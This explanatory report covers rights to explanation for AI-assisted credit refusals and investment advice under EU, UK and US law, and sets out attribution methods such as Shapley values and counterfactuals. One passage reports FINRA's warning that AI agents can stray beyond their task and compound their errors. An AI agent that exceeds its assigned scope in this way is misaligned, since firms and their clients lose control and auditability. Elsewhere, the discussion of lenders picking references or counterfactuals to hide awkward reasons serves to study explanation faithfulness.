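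A consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private lender. If a state is late in adopting the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't create a right that the existing law excludes. A refused borrower, or a lender writing its refusal letters, should therefore start with the national statute.

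The directive also protects only consumers, so Article 18 doesn't apply if the plumber wants the money for a work van. It generally covers only loans up to €100,000, and a separate directive covers mortgages.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, could help the plumber with the van. Annex III lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Article 86 gives anyone affected by a decision based on such a system's output a right to an explanation. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

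Under *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the organisation that uses the AI system (the "deployer") must provide the explanation. Here that is the lender, even if a software company built the model. The lender must give "clear and meaningful" explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it covers a decision that an underwriter made on the basis of a score. A lender also cannot take its system out of the high-risk category by adding an underwriter. In draft guidelines that Kowalski summarises, the Commission classifies a system by its purpose, regardless of human involvement. The Commission also treats several AI systems as one if they together influence an individual decision. These could include the model that scored the plumber and the language model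 that wrote the memo for the underwriter.

The explanation for the plumber might read as follows. The score of 572 was too low for automatic approval, so the lender referred the case to an underwriter. Software summarised the file, and the underwriter then refused the loan because repayments would have taken 46% of income, above the 40% limit. The plumber learns from this that the income calculation decided the case, so a new tax return would help more than an argument about recent credit applications.

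BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A more sceptical opinion published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the Article 86 right may have limited practical impact because it remains secondary to the GDPR's right to explanation.

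The text supports the scepticism, since Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. CK could get her explanation under the GDPR, and the plumber with the kitchen can get one under the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 therefore matters mostly for loans that fall outside the directive and where a person made the decision, such as a business loan to a sole trader. It may also give consumers an account of the AI system's role, although a good explanation under the directive would usually include that.

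### Did Article 86 move to December 2027?

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems (such as human oversight), and the duties of the firms that supply and use them. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready.

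The postponement does not apply to Article 86, which the contents list beside the European Commission's *Article 86* places in Chapter IX. The amending law changes nothing between Articles 77 and 95. Provisions without a special date apply from the general date, which Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms is still 2 August 2026. The online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives that date for Article 86. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm White & Case likewise describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III and warns businesses that other obligations relevant to high-risk systems continue to apply.

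Formally, then, the right has applied since August. Two other provisions make it doubtful that a refused borrower can use it.

Article 6(2) of the AI Act, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the part of Chapter III that has been postponed. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm the delay. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so no decision can yet be based on a high-risk system. The borrower could reply that Article 86 refers to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", and that the annex already lists credit scoring. The reason for the delay, that technical standards are not ready, also applies poorly to Article 86, because a lender can explain a refusal without them.

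The other provision is Article 111(2), on systems already in use. Under the amended text, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use from all of the Act except its list of prohibited practices, and so from Article 86. The exemption would last beyond December 2027 for any model whose design the lender did not significantly change. But a literal reading would also exempt older high-risk systems from the transparency rules in Article 50, which White & Case advises businesses to follow now. The recital on this grace period deals with suppliers' duties and certification, which suggests that the drafters intended a narrower exemption.

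The lender's case looks stronger until December 2027, because the borrower has to defeat two separate arguments. After that date only the grace period is left, and lenders who regularly rebuild their models may lose it. A sole trader may also not know there is anything to ask about, because the Act's duty to tell people they are subject to a high-risk system is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A trader who did ask and got no answer might struggle to find an authority to complain to, since several member states had not yet appointed theirs when Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared.

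### The United Kingdom

UK law used to follow the GDPR's rule, which forbids significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. A lender may now generally make such decisions if it has safeguards in place.

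Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase the ICO tries to clarify in its guidance. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes credit scoring. Under Article 22D, the government can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

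Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health information. If the plumber's bank transactions reveal the hospital stay and the model uses that information, the lender can't leave the decision to software without explicit consent or a specific legal basis in the public interest.

Article 22C requires the lender to have safeguards that give the applicant information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The applicant with the stranger's default, whom software refused at 555, has all these rights. The plumber at 572 has them only if the underwriter's involvement was not meaningful.

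Article 22C requires "information" about the decision but doesn't specify that this must include the main reasons. An applicant who wants more can use the right of access, which the UK retained, to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when interpreting those words, but the judgment doesn't bind them because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

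The FCA has stated that its rules do not directly address the explainability of AI. They do contain general duties, above all the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to communicate in a way that customers can understand. A lender that sends confusing refusal letters might breach this duty, but it does not prescribe a list of reasons to include.

UK law also has no counterpart to Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive or to Article 86. If an underwriter refuses a British applicant after looking at an AI-generated score and memo, the applicant has no specific right to learn what part the score or memo played, provided the underwriter's involvement was meaningful. In the EU, a consumer refused in the same way could demand an explanation and ask for a review.

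| Right | Trigger | Content of the explanation | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with significant effects, and a request | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Any automated processing of personal data in assessing a consumer, and a request | The assessment, with the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |
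| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with significant effects based on a high-risk system's output, including one made by a person | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; for credit scoring, arguably not before 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, with no list of reasons prescribed | 5 February 2026 |
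| UK GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with significant effects, and a request | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 25 May 2018, originally as EU law |

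## What must be explained when AI helps to give investment advice

A firm that gives investment advice has to justify its recommendation by showing that it suits the particular client. There is usually no refusal to explain.

The two duties call for different explanations. Suppose software recommends putting 65% of a client's savings in shares because the client scored 7 out of 10 on a risk questionnaire. "You scored 7" is a faithful explanation, similar to what a refused borrower would be owed, but it doesn't justify the recommendation if the client needs half the money next year. An adviser who compares the portfolio with the client's pension, debts and plans may be able to justify the recommendation on grounds the software didn't use. The risk is that someone who has to produce a justification can nearly always find one, and a language model can draft it in seconds.

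### The European suitability report

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm must assess suitability before it advises a client or manages their portfolio. It must find out what the client knows about investing, how much they can afford to lose, what they want to achieve and how much risk they are willing to take. Without this information, it must not make a recommendation. The investment must meet the client's objectives, and the client must be able to bear the possible losses and understand the risks.

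A retail client normally receives a suitability report before the trade. It outlines the advice and explains how that advice fits the client's objectives and circumstances, including how long they want to invest, their attitude to risk and their capacity for loss. If the advice is to switch investments, the firm must be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs. The report doesn't have to describe any model. The firm remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment even when an automated system carries it out.

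The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, applied these duties to AI in *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). ESMA expects firms to check the accuracy of the information that goes into an AI system, and to check frequently afterwards what clients were told. Firms should test their algorithms in various market conditions and keep records of the data sources, the algorithms and any changes to them. They should also tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot. These expectations also apply when an adviser pastes a client's details into a public chatbot without management's knowledge.

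ESMA identifies over-reliance on AI by both firms and clients as a risk. But it sets no standard for how many errors a firm's controls must catch, so a firm could carry out every check on the list without knowing how many unsuitable recommendations get through.

In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a package of retail investment laws that revises the suitability rules. Because the package amends a directive, member states have to write the changes into national law before firms must follow them. Firms worked under the existing rules in 2026.

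### Two standards in the United States

American law distinguishes between investment advisers and broker-dealers. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which requires them to be loyal and to give advice in the client's best interest. Broker-dealers, who trade securities for customers, must follow Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) when they make recommendations to retail customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both. A company whose AI tool generates investment advice may have to register as an adviser under the 1940 Act, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025).

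Under Reg BI, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, and may not put its own interests first. Disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough to comply. But neither standard generally requires the firm to give each client a written justification like the European report. Reg BI doesn't require brokers to record their reasons for every recommendation, although many firms make their staff do so.

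The records that do exist can be poor. The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, lists faults that its examiners found at firms. Some firms required a written rationale but didn't follow up when it was generic. Others overlooked employees who had recorded the same rationale for quite different customers. Some had no procedure for supervisors to determine whether a recommended account type was in the customer's best interest. These firms had the paperwork for formal review but failed at substantive review. Supervisors could at least have noticed the repeated wording, but a language model can phrase the same empty rationale differently for every customer, which would remove that clue.

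In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule aimed more directly at software. It would have required firms that use technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour to eliminate or neutralise any resulting conflicts of interest that put the firm first. Critics objected that the definition of such technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so AI remains subject to the general duties. A firm whose software favours its own funds can therefore still address the conflict partly through disclosure, as long as the recommendation meets the standard.

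The main change in 2026 was in what examiners look for. The SEC (2026) named investment recommendations and "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, among its priorities for fiscal year 2027. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that examiners will check whether a product's volatility, time horizon and costs, including exit costs, fit the client's profile. They will also look closely at brokers' recommendations to older investors and retirement savers. According to the National Law Review, the previous year's priorities already included checking whether automated tools produce decisions in line with investors' profiles.

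A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). In its report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA warns that AI agents can stray beyond their task and compound their own errors, and that firms may struggle to audit what the agents did. It suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs, establish clear authority to shut agents down, and give agents no access to trading or payment systems. *GenAI*, the chapter on the subject in FINRA's previous report, suggested that firms store prompts and outputs and record which version of a model they used. Without such records, a reviewer who reopens a file six months later may be unable to reproduce the recommendation.

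### The UK rules and the Consumer Duty

The UK's suitability rules come from MiFID II and are now in the FCA's handbook. An adviser must collect much the same information as under MiFID II and give the client a suitability report that explains why the recommendation fits. The UK has no separate AI law for financial services, and Deloitte's *Artificial Intelligence and data* does not expect one.

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and monitor the outcomes customers get. Well-written suitability letters don't satisfy this duty if clients hold portfolios that could lose more than they can afford. It is hard for firms to decide what to monitor, because investment returns are a poor measure of whether advice was good.

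Targeted support, a service that firms with the right permission have been able to offer since 6 April 2026, requires a different justification. The firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics, such as holding large sums in cash, and makes the same suggestion to everyone in it without assessing each person's full circumstances. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the suggestion suits the group and whether the customer belongs in it. If software puts someone with large debts in the cash-rich group, that person receives a suggestion that suits the group but not them.

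### Why the AI Act lists credit scoring but not investment advice

Annex III of the AI Act lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not investment advice. According to the Act's recitals, credit scores determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity, and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. An investment recommendation rarely denies anyone access to money or services. The Act gives no explicit reason for omitting advice, but this difference is probably a large part of the reason. MiFID II also already regulated advice in detail. Deloitte expects supervisors to assess AI in financial advice mainly under their existing conduct rules.

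As a result, investment clients don't have the right to an explanation under Article 86, and the Act's requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems won't apply to advice software even after December 2027. The GDPR seldom fills the gap, because a recommendation the client can turn down is usually not a decision with significant effects. A client whose portfolio the software trades without asking has a better argument for protection under the GDPR. A wealth manager that also lends may have to follow both the credit and investment rules for the same client.

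Investment clients have an advantage over borrowers in how they receive explanations. A European client receives the suitability report without having to ask, and normally before committing any money, whereas a refused borrower must request an explanation afterwards. But the report covers the recommendation's merits, and the client may learn little from it about what the software contributed.

### A client two years from retirement

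Suppose a 63-year-old client has savings of £400,000, with 40% in shares and the rest in bonds. She will stop work in two years and then draw £20,000 a year to top up her state pension. The firm's software recommends raising the proportion in shares to 65%. The draft letter cites her long time horizon, her above-average willingness to take risk and the need to keep up with inflation.

That could be good advice, because she may live for another thirty years and inflation can badly erode the value of bonds over that time. To find out whether it suits her, a reviewer has to trace five things.

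| What to trace | What the letter or file states | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Client facts | She needs the money in "more than ten years" | Withdrawals start in two years; she thought the question was about when the money would run out |
| Risk profile | 7 out of 10 | The questions cover her willingness to take risk but not her ability to absorb a loss |
| Step from profile to portfolio | 65% in shares | The firm's table gives 65% for a score of 7 and ten years or more, but 45% if withdrawals start within five years |
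| Costs | The new funds charge 0.9% a year | Her present funds charge 0.3%, so the switch costs an extra £2,400 a year |
| Conflicts of interest | The funds come from an "approved list" | The list contains only funds run by the firm's own group |

The missing question about losses matters a good deal here. If shares fell by 40% and her bonds held their value, she would lose £64,000 with her present portfolio and £104,000 with the recommended one. The extra £40,000 loss equals two years of withdrawals at £20,000 a year. Her next year's withdrawals would be 6.8% of what remained in the recommended portfolio, compared with 6% in the present one, and she would have no salary to rebuild her savings.

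The effect of the misunderstood question is easier to check. The reviewer corrects the answer, runs the software again and gets 45%. This shows that the extra 20 percentage points came from the mistake about her time horizon. It doesn't prove that 45% is right, since the table may be badly designed, which is for the firm's model validators to check. If a second client had the same score and an employer's pension that covered all her spending, 65% might suit her.

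A technical explanation of how the software ranked the funds would not reveal the conflict of interest, because the software could rank only the funds on the list and may have ranked them perfectly. One good practice in FINRA's 2026 report addresses this by having firms code their recommendation tools to consider the costs of both their own and other companies' products. The reviewer also has to consider leaving the client's portfolio unchanged, an option that a program built to propose portfolios may not include.

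None of the findings in the table's last column appear in the letter, and an adviser cannot discover them from the letter alone. The adviser also needs the client's original answers or a conversation with her, the firm's allocation table, the charges on both sets of funds, and the criteria for the approved list.

### Why returns rarely reveal bad advice

A firm can't replace this work by waiting to see how the portfolios perform, because a loss is weak evidence that the advice was bad. Suppose a suitable portfolio has an average return of 5% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, and that returns follow a normal distribution. In about two-thirds of years, the return falls between −10% and 20%. Zero is a third of a standard deviation below the average, so the portfolio loses money in about 37% of years. Even over ten years, the average annual return has about a 15% chance of being negative.

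Detecting slightly worse advice takes far longer. Say the firm wants to know whether a portfolio's true average is 5% or only 4%. After *n* years, the observed average has a standard error, or typical distance from the true average, of 15 ÷ √*n* percentage points. For the one-point gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance,

*n* = (2 × 15 ÷ 1)² = 900 years

Ten thousand clients with similar portfolios all go through the same market falls, so their results amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent tests. Comparing two portfolios over the same years works better because it cancels out the movements they share. If the gap between them varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 points, the calculation still gives 36 years, which is longer than most retirements.

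A reviewer can learn much more about costs from documents than from returns. The retirement client's new funds charge 0.6 percentage points a year more than her old ones. By the first calculation, it would take 2,500 years of returns to detect a difference of that size, but anyone can find it in a minute by comparing the two price lists.

Past returns give a better estimate of a portfolio's risk than of its average return. Five years of monthly returns give a reasonable estimate of how much a portfolio fluctuates, so a firm can notice when a supposedly cautious portfolio is fluctuating as much as a stock index. But the firm can't tell from returns that the client misunderstood a question about when she would need the money.

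Complaints are also a weak guide to whether advice was suitable. Clients probably complain more after their portfolios fall, whether or not the portfolios were suitable, and a client with an unsuitable portfolio has little reason to complain while it is rising. A UK firm meeting the Consumer Duty's monitoring requirement would learn more by re-examining a sample of files against the facts known on the day of the advice.

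### How well people judge automated advice

There are few experiments on this question. Most test clients rather than advisers, and none of those described here measures how many unsuitable recommendations a professional reviewer catches.

The most informative study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), had 64 participants and took place in a laboratory. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. A language model interviewed them for about five minutes to find out what the investor wanted, then discussed a series of companies with them. The participants rated each company as an investment. A financial expert had scored the same companies against the investor's needs, so the researchers could compare the participants' rankings with the expert's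 scores.

The model often matched human advisers at finding out what the investor wanted, but it had trouble with conflicting wishes. When it misunderstood the investor, its advice had little effect or even steered participants towards unsuitable companies. The retirement client had a similar problem, since one misread answer undermined everything that followed. Participants also judged the advice poorly, preferring and trusting an adviser with an extroverted manner over a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. They were role-playing with none of their own money at stake, and newer models may interview people better. Still, the finding counts against using client satisfaction as evidence that advice is suitable.

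Presentation also mattered in a pilot by FCA staff, though it concerned savings accounts rather than investments. In *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) gave participants guidance through a page of questions and answers, a chatbot, or both. Those who had only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account, even if they used it a lot. The chatbot accepted only preset questions, so the result may not apply to one that people can talk to freely.

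*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), a larger survey experiment with 285 American adults, varied the style of the advice and whether its source was labelled correctly, wrongly or not at all. Participants rated how clear, trustworthy and misleading the advice seemed. The facts and the recommendation stayed the same across styles, so the experiment can isolate the effect of presentation but can't test whether people notice a wrong recommendation.

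In a small pilot for *Fund2Persona* (2026), which builds AI advisers modelled on investment funds, five people from the finance industry and ten experienced investors each compared ten pairs of personalised recommendations and chose the better one in each pair. Language models judged the same pairs and agreed with the people 78.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This agreement measures shared preferences, and both the people and the models may have preferred the better-written answer to the more suitable one.

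## Producing accurate reasons from a scoring model

A lender with a complex scoring model needs a separate method to identify which factors lowered an applicant's score. How the lender sets up that method can change the reasons on the notice, even if the model and the application stay the same.

A very small model is enough to show this:

score = 100 − 10A − 20B − 30AB

A is 1 if the applicant has high debt, B is 1 if the applicant has recently missed a payment, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term subtracts another 30 points if the applicant has both problems. The lender approves applicants who score 70 or more.

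| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 100 | Approve |
| High debt only | 90 | Approve |
| Missed payment only | 80 | Approve |
| Both | 40 | Refuse |

The lender has just refused an applicant with both problems and needs reasons for the notice.

### Points lost on a scorecard

On an ordinary scorecard, the main reasons are the factors on which the applicant lost the most points compared with other people. The CFPB's commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

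The commentary allows lenders to compare a refused applicant with either the average applicant or those with the lowest passing score, and the two comparisons can give different reasons. The first two penalties are 10 points for high debt and 20 for a missed payment. If one applicant in five has high debt and one in ten has missed a payment, the average applicant loses 2 points on each. The refused applicant is then 8 points below average on debt and 18 below on missed payments, so the missed payment comes first. But the lowest passing score in this model is 80, and everyone who gets it has a missed payment and no high debt. Compared with them, the refused applicant is 10 points worse on debt and no worse on missed payments, so debt is the only reason.

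A lender could list both factors from a two-factor model, but a real model may have dozens. A notice usually has room for about four, so the ranking determines which factors the applicant isn't told about.

The first two penalties also account for only 30 of the 60 points that the applicant lost. The other 30 come from the combination. A lender could treat "high debt together with a recent missed payment" as a separate factor, which works if its analysts wrote that term themselves. But a gradient boosting model can contain thousands of such combinations that nobody has named, so the lender needs a rule for dividing their points among the individual factors.

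### Shapley attribution

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for sharing the gains from a cooperative game among its players. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written at the US bank Wells Fargo, applies a version of it to credit refusals. The lender picks an approved applicant as a reference, changes that applicant's factors one at a time to match the refused applicant's, and records the points lost at each step. The losses depend on the order of the changes, so the method averages them over all possible orders.

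An applicant with neither problem scores 100. Adding the debt first lowers the score by 10 points, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by another 50. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers the score by 20 and the debt by another 40. On average, the debt accounts for (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points and the missed payment for (50 + 20) ÷ 2 = 35, which add up to the full gap of 60. Each factor's share is its own penalty plus half of the joint penalty.

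For *n* factors, the points attributed to factor *k* are

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S) − v(S ∪ {k}) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors other than *k*, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for everything else. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before *k*. With two factors, this share is always one half.

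If a scorecard has no joint penalties, the order doesn't matter, and Shapley attribution gives the same answer as counting the points lost. The calculation needs a score for every possible mixture, which is 4 scores for two factors, 64 for six and more than a billion for thirty. Lenders with large models therefore have to group their features or use an approximation.

### How the reference changes the notice

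The 25 and 35 points depend on the choice of a flawless applicant as the reference. Any other approved applicant gives a different split.

| Approved applicant used as reference | Gap in score | Points for high debt | Points for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| High debt only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Missed payment only | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the reference also has high debt, replacing the applicant's debt with the reference's doesn't change the score, so debt gets no points and doesn't appear on the notice. The same is true of a missed payment if the reference has one. All three rows accurately describe the same model and the same refusal, but each compares the applicant with a different reference.

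Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They say it is common to use a reference with excellent values on every factor, but suggest that more typical values, such as medians, may be more reasonable. They also consider the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega examine this procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) and argue for a reference near the boundary. An adverse action notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval, and a comparison with someone who passed easily would include gaps they didn't need to close.

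That is a good argument, but following it can keep an important reason out of the notice. In the small model, the approved applicant nearest the cut-off is the one with a missed payment and a score of 80. The notice would then give debt as the only reason, and an applicant whose missed payment was a bureau's mistake would not be prompted to check it.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses a simulation to test how often the reference matters in a more realistic model. Sudjianto and Burakov generated credit files, trained a gradient boosting model and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained a sample of the refusals twice, comparing each person first with 50 random applicants who had only just passed, and then with the 50 who had only just passed and whom the model treated as most similar to that person. The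 main reason for refusal changed for 32% of the sampled applicants.

One of these applicants had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their credit card limit. The random group also used an average of 53% of their limits, but only about half of them had ever been 30 days late, so the main reason in that comparison was the applicant's late payments. Everyone in the similar group had been late, and they used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the main reason. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large, but the 32% covers all the refusals they sampled.

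A lender should therefore choose its reference policy in advance, write down why, and apply it to every applicant. Otherwise it could pick whichever reference gives the least awkward reason for each refusal.

### Counterfactual explanation

The small model yields two counterfactuals. The applicant would have scored 80 without the debt, or 90 without the missed payment. Either change would have led to approval.

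Nobody could work this out from the Shapley values. Paying off the debt would also remove the joint penalty, but the values attribute only 25 points to the debt. They therefore suggest that paying it off would raise the score to 65, which is 5 points short of what the applicant needs. A second lender might use the scorecard 100 − 25A − 35B. The same applicant would score 40 there too, with the same Shapley values of 25 and 35 against a flawless reference, but paying off the debt would leave the score at 65. The two lenders could therefore send identical notices to people who should do different things.

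Shapley attribution can also leave the most useful factors off the notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 units on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley attribution gives the history and the balances 2 units each, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Correcting either the history or the balances would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor.

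Testing one change at a time can miss the reasons for a low score. Suppose a lender deducts 60 points if an applicant has high debt, a missed payment or both. For someone with both, removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so a search for single changes finds no reason, while Shapley attribution sensibly assigns 30 points to each factor. A lender can run both methods and have someone review the cases where they disagree.

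The lender chooses which counterfactual to give, so it can leave out an embarrassing one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. It doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Even an honestly chosen counterfactual may be of little use. If an applicant is told she would have been approved without a missed payment, and she did miss it, she can only wait for it to matter less.

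### Overlapping data, conflicting tests and rival models

Correlated features can also change the ranking. Suppose the lender starts buying reports from two credit bureaus, both of which record the same missed payment, and its model gives each record half the weight. Every applicant's score stays the same, but Shapley attribution now gives each copy of the missed payment 17.5 points, so the debt moves to the top of the list with 25.

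Grouping the two copies restores the original 35 points. Sudjianto and Burakov similarly treat a customer's card balance, limit and utilisation as one group. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create an applicant who couldn't exist. But the group's total doesn't show whether the notice should mention a high balance or a low limit.

When there are too many groups to calculate every mixture, software calculates only a sample of the mixtures. Martens and colleagues point out that two runs on the same applicant can then give different main reasons. A lender can check for this by running the calculation twice.

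Testing whether an explanation is faithful doesn't settle every disagreement either, because the tests can conflict. One common test removes the factors listed in the explanation and measures how much the score changes. Another keeps only those factors and checks whether they are enough to produce the same result. Suppose a notice lists only the missed payment. Removing the missed payment raises the score by 50 points, so the notice does well on the first test. But an applicant with only a missed payment scores 80 and gets the loan, so the notice does badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that a lender has to decide what applicants should learn from the notice before choosing a test.

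Finally, two models can be about equally accurate and still give different reasons. The model with the joint penalty and the scorecard 100 − 25A − 35B make the same decision about everyone except applicants with only a missed payment, who score 80 on the first and 65 on the second. If the lender has few such people in its records, it has little evidence for preferring either model. In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov retrained the model with two other gradient boosting programs and compared each refused applicant with the same people as before. The main reason stayed the same for 94% to 97% of applicants, so around one in twenty would have received a different main reason because the lender used different software. The simulation had only six groups of factors, and a model with hundreds of overlapping features might well be less stable.

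### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study for the US non-profit FinRegLab, compares explanation tools from seven technology companies and some open-source tools. Blattner and Spiess knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools in consumer lending. They tested the tools on credit models ranging from a logistic regression, which is close to an ordinary scorecard, to a neural network with hundreds of features. All the models used real US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017.

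Nobody knew the true reasons for a refusal, so the researchers tested each tool by improving the features it had picked out for a refused applicant and measuring how much the predicted risk of default fell. They then did the same with features chosen at random and with features closely correlated with the tool's choices. Improving the features picked by the better tools lowered the predicted risk more than improving either of the other sets. Other tools did no better than the random choices, so a lender relying on them could have sent out notices with more or less arbitrary reasons. The gap between good and bad tools was wider for the complex models.

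The good tools also largely agreed with one another once the researchers grouped related features. A simple model may have a single factor for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate factors for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may choose different ones. Grouping removed most of these disagreements.

The data provider had hidden the descriptions of some features, so the study couldn't test how well lenders translate a feature into a reason an applicant would understand. Earnest's notices allegedly went wrong at this step. The models were also less refined than the ones lenders use, and the vendors may have changed their products since. The results therefore don't show which tool to buy today, but a lender can run the same comparison against random features on its own model.

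In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the formula for default risk themselves, so they could check the model's reasons against known answers. They calculated each refused applicant's main reason from both the trained model and the true formula, using the same reference applicants. Errors in the model changed the main reason for about 7% of applicants, compared with 32% when the reference group changed. Real models may not fit their data as well as this one did, but the result suggests that lenders should give at least as much attention to choosing the reference group as to the model's accuracy.

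### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

Suppose the missed payment in the small model belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant has only the debt, so they should have scored 90 and received the loan. Shapley attribution against a flawless reference still correctly gives the missed payment 35 points, because the model did take off points for it. A notice that lists "recent missed payment" therefore explains the model's decision accurately, even though the decision is wrong.

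Faithfulness tests cannot catch this mistake, because they compare the explanation with the model, and the two agree. The error is in the data and can be found only by comparing the data with what happened.

An explanation can also be unfaithful even when the decision is right. Martens and colleagues give the example of a notice that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. An applicant who relied on that notice could stay in the same job for a year without improving their chances. They also distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Shapley values and counterfactuals explain only why the system denied credit.

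An underwriter who sees "missed payment: 35 points" in the file knows which entry to check first, but not whether it is true.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show people when a decision is wrong. The usual hope is that people will spot errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. The researchers assume that the common sense is right and ask what follows.

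Suppose a counterfactual shows that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with £1 less debt. Common sense suggests that two people who differ by £1 should get the same decision, so one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the rejection.

They reach similar results for two other methods, LIME and anchors. LIME fits a simple linear model to the scoring model's outputs for slightly altered versions of the applicant. It might show that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, which seems backwards. That would prove the scoring model's estimates are off somewhere near this applicant, but the refusal could still be correct. Anchors are rules that almost always produce the same decision for similar people, such as "high debt and a missed payment lead to refusal". If such a rule conflicts with what a sensible lender would do, at least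 one nearby decision is wrong, though perhaps not this one. Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so none of this is a strong reason to reverse a particular refusal.

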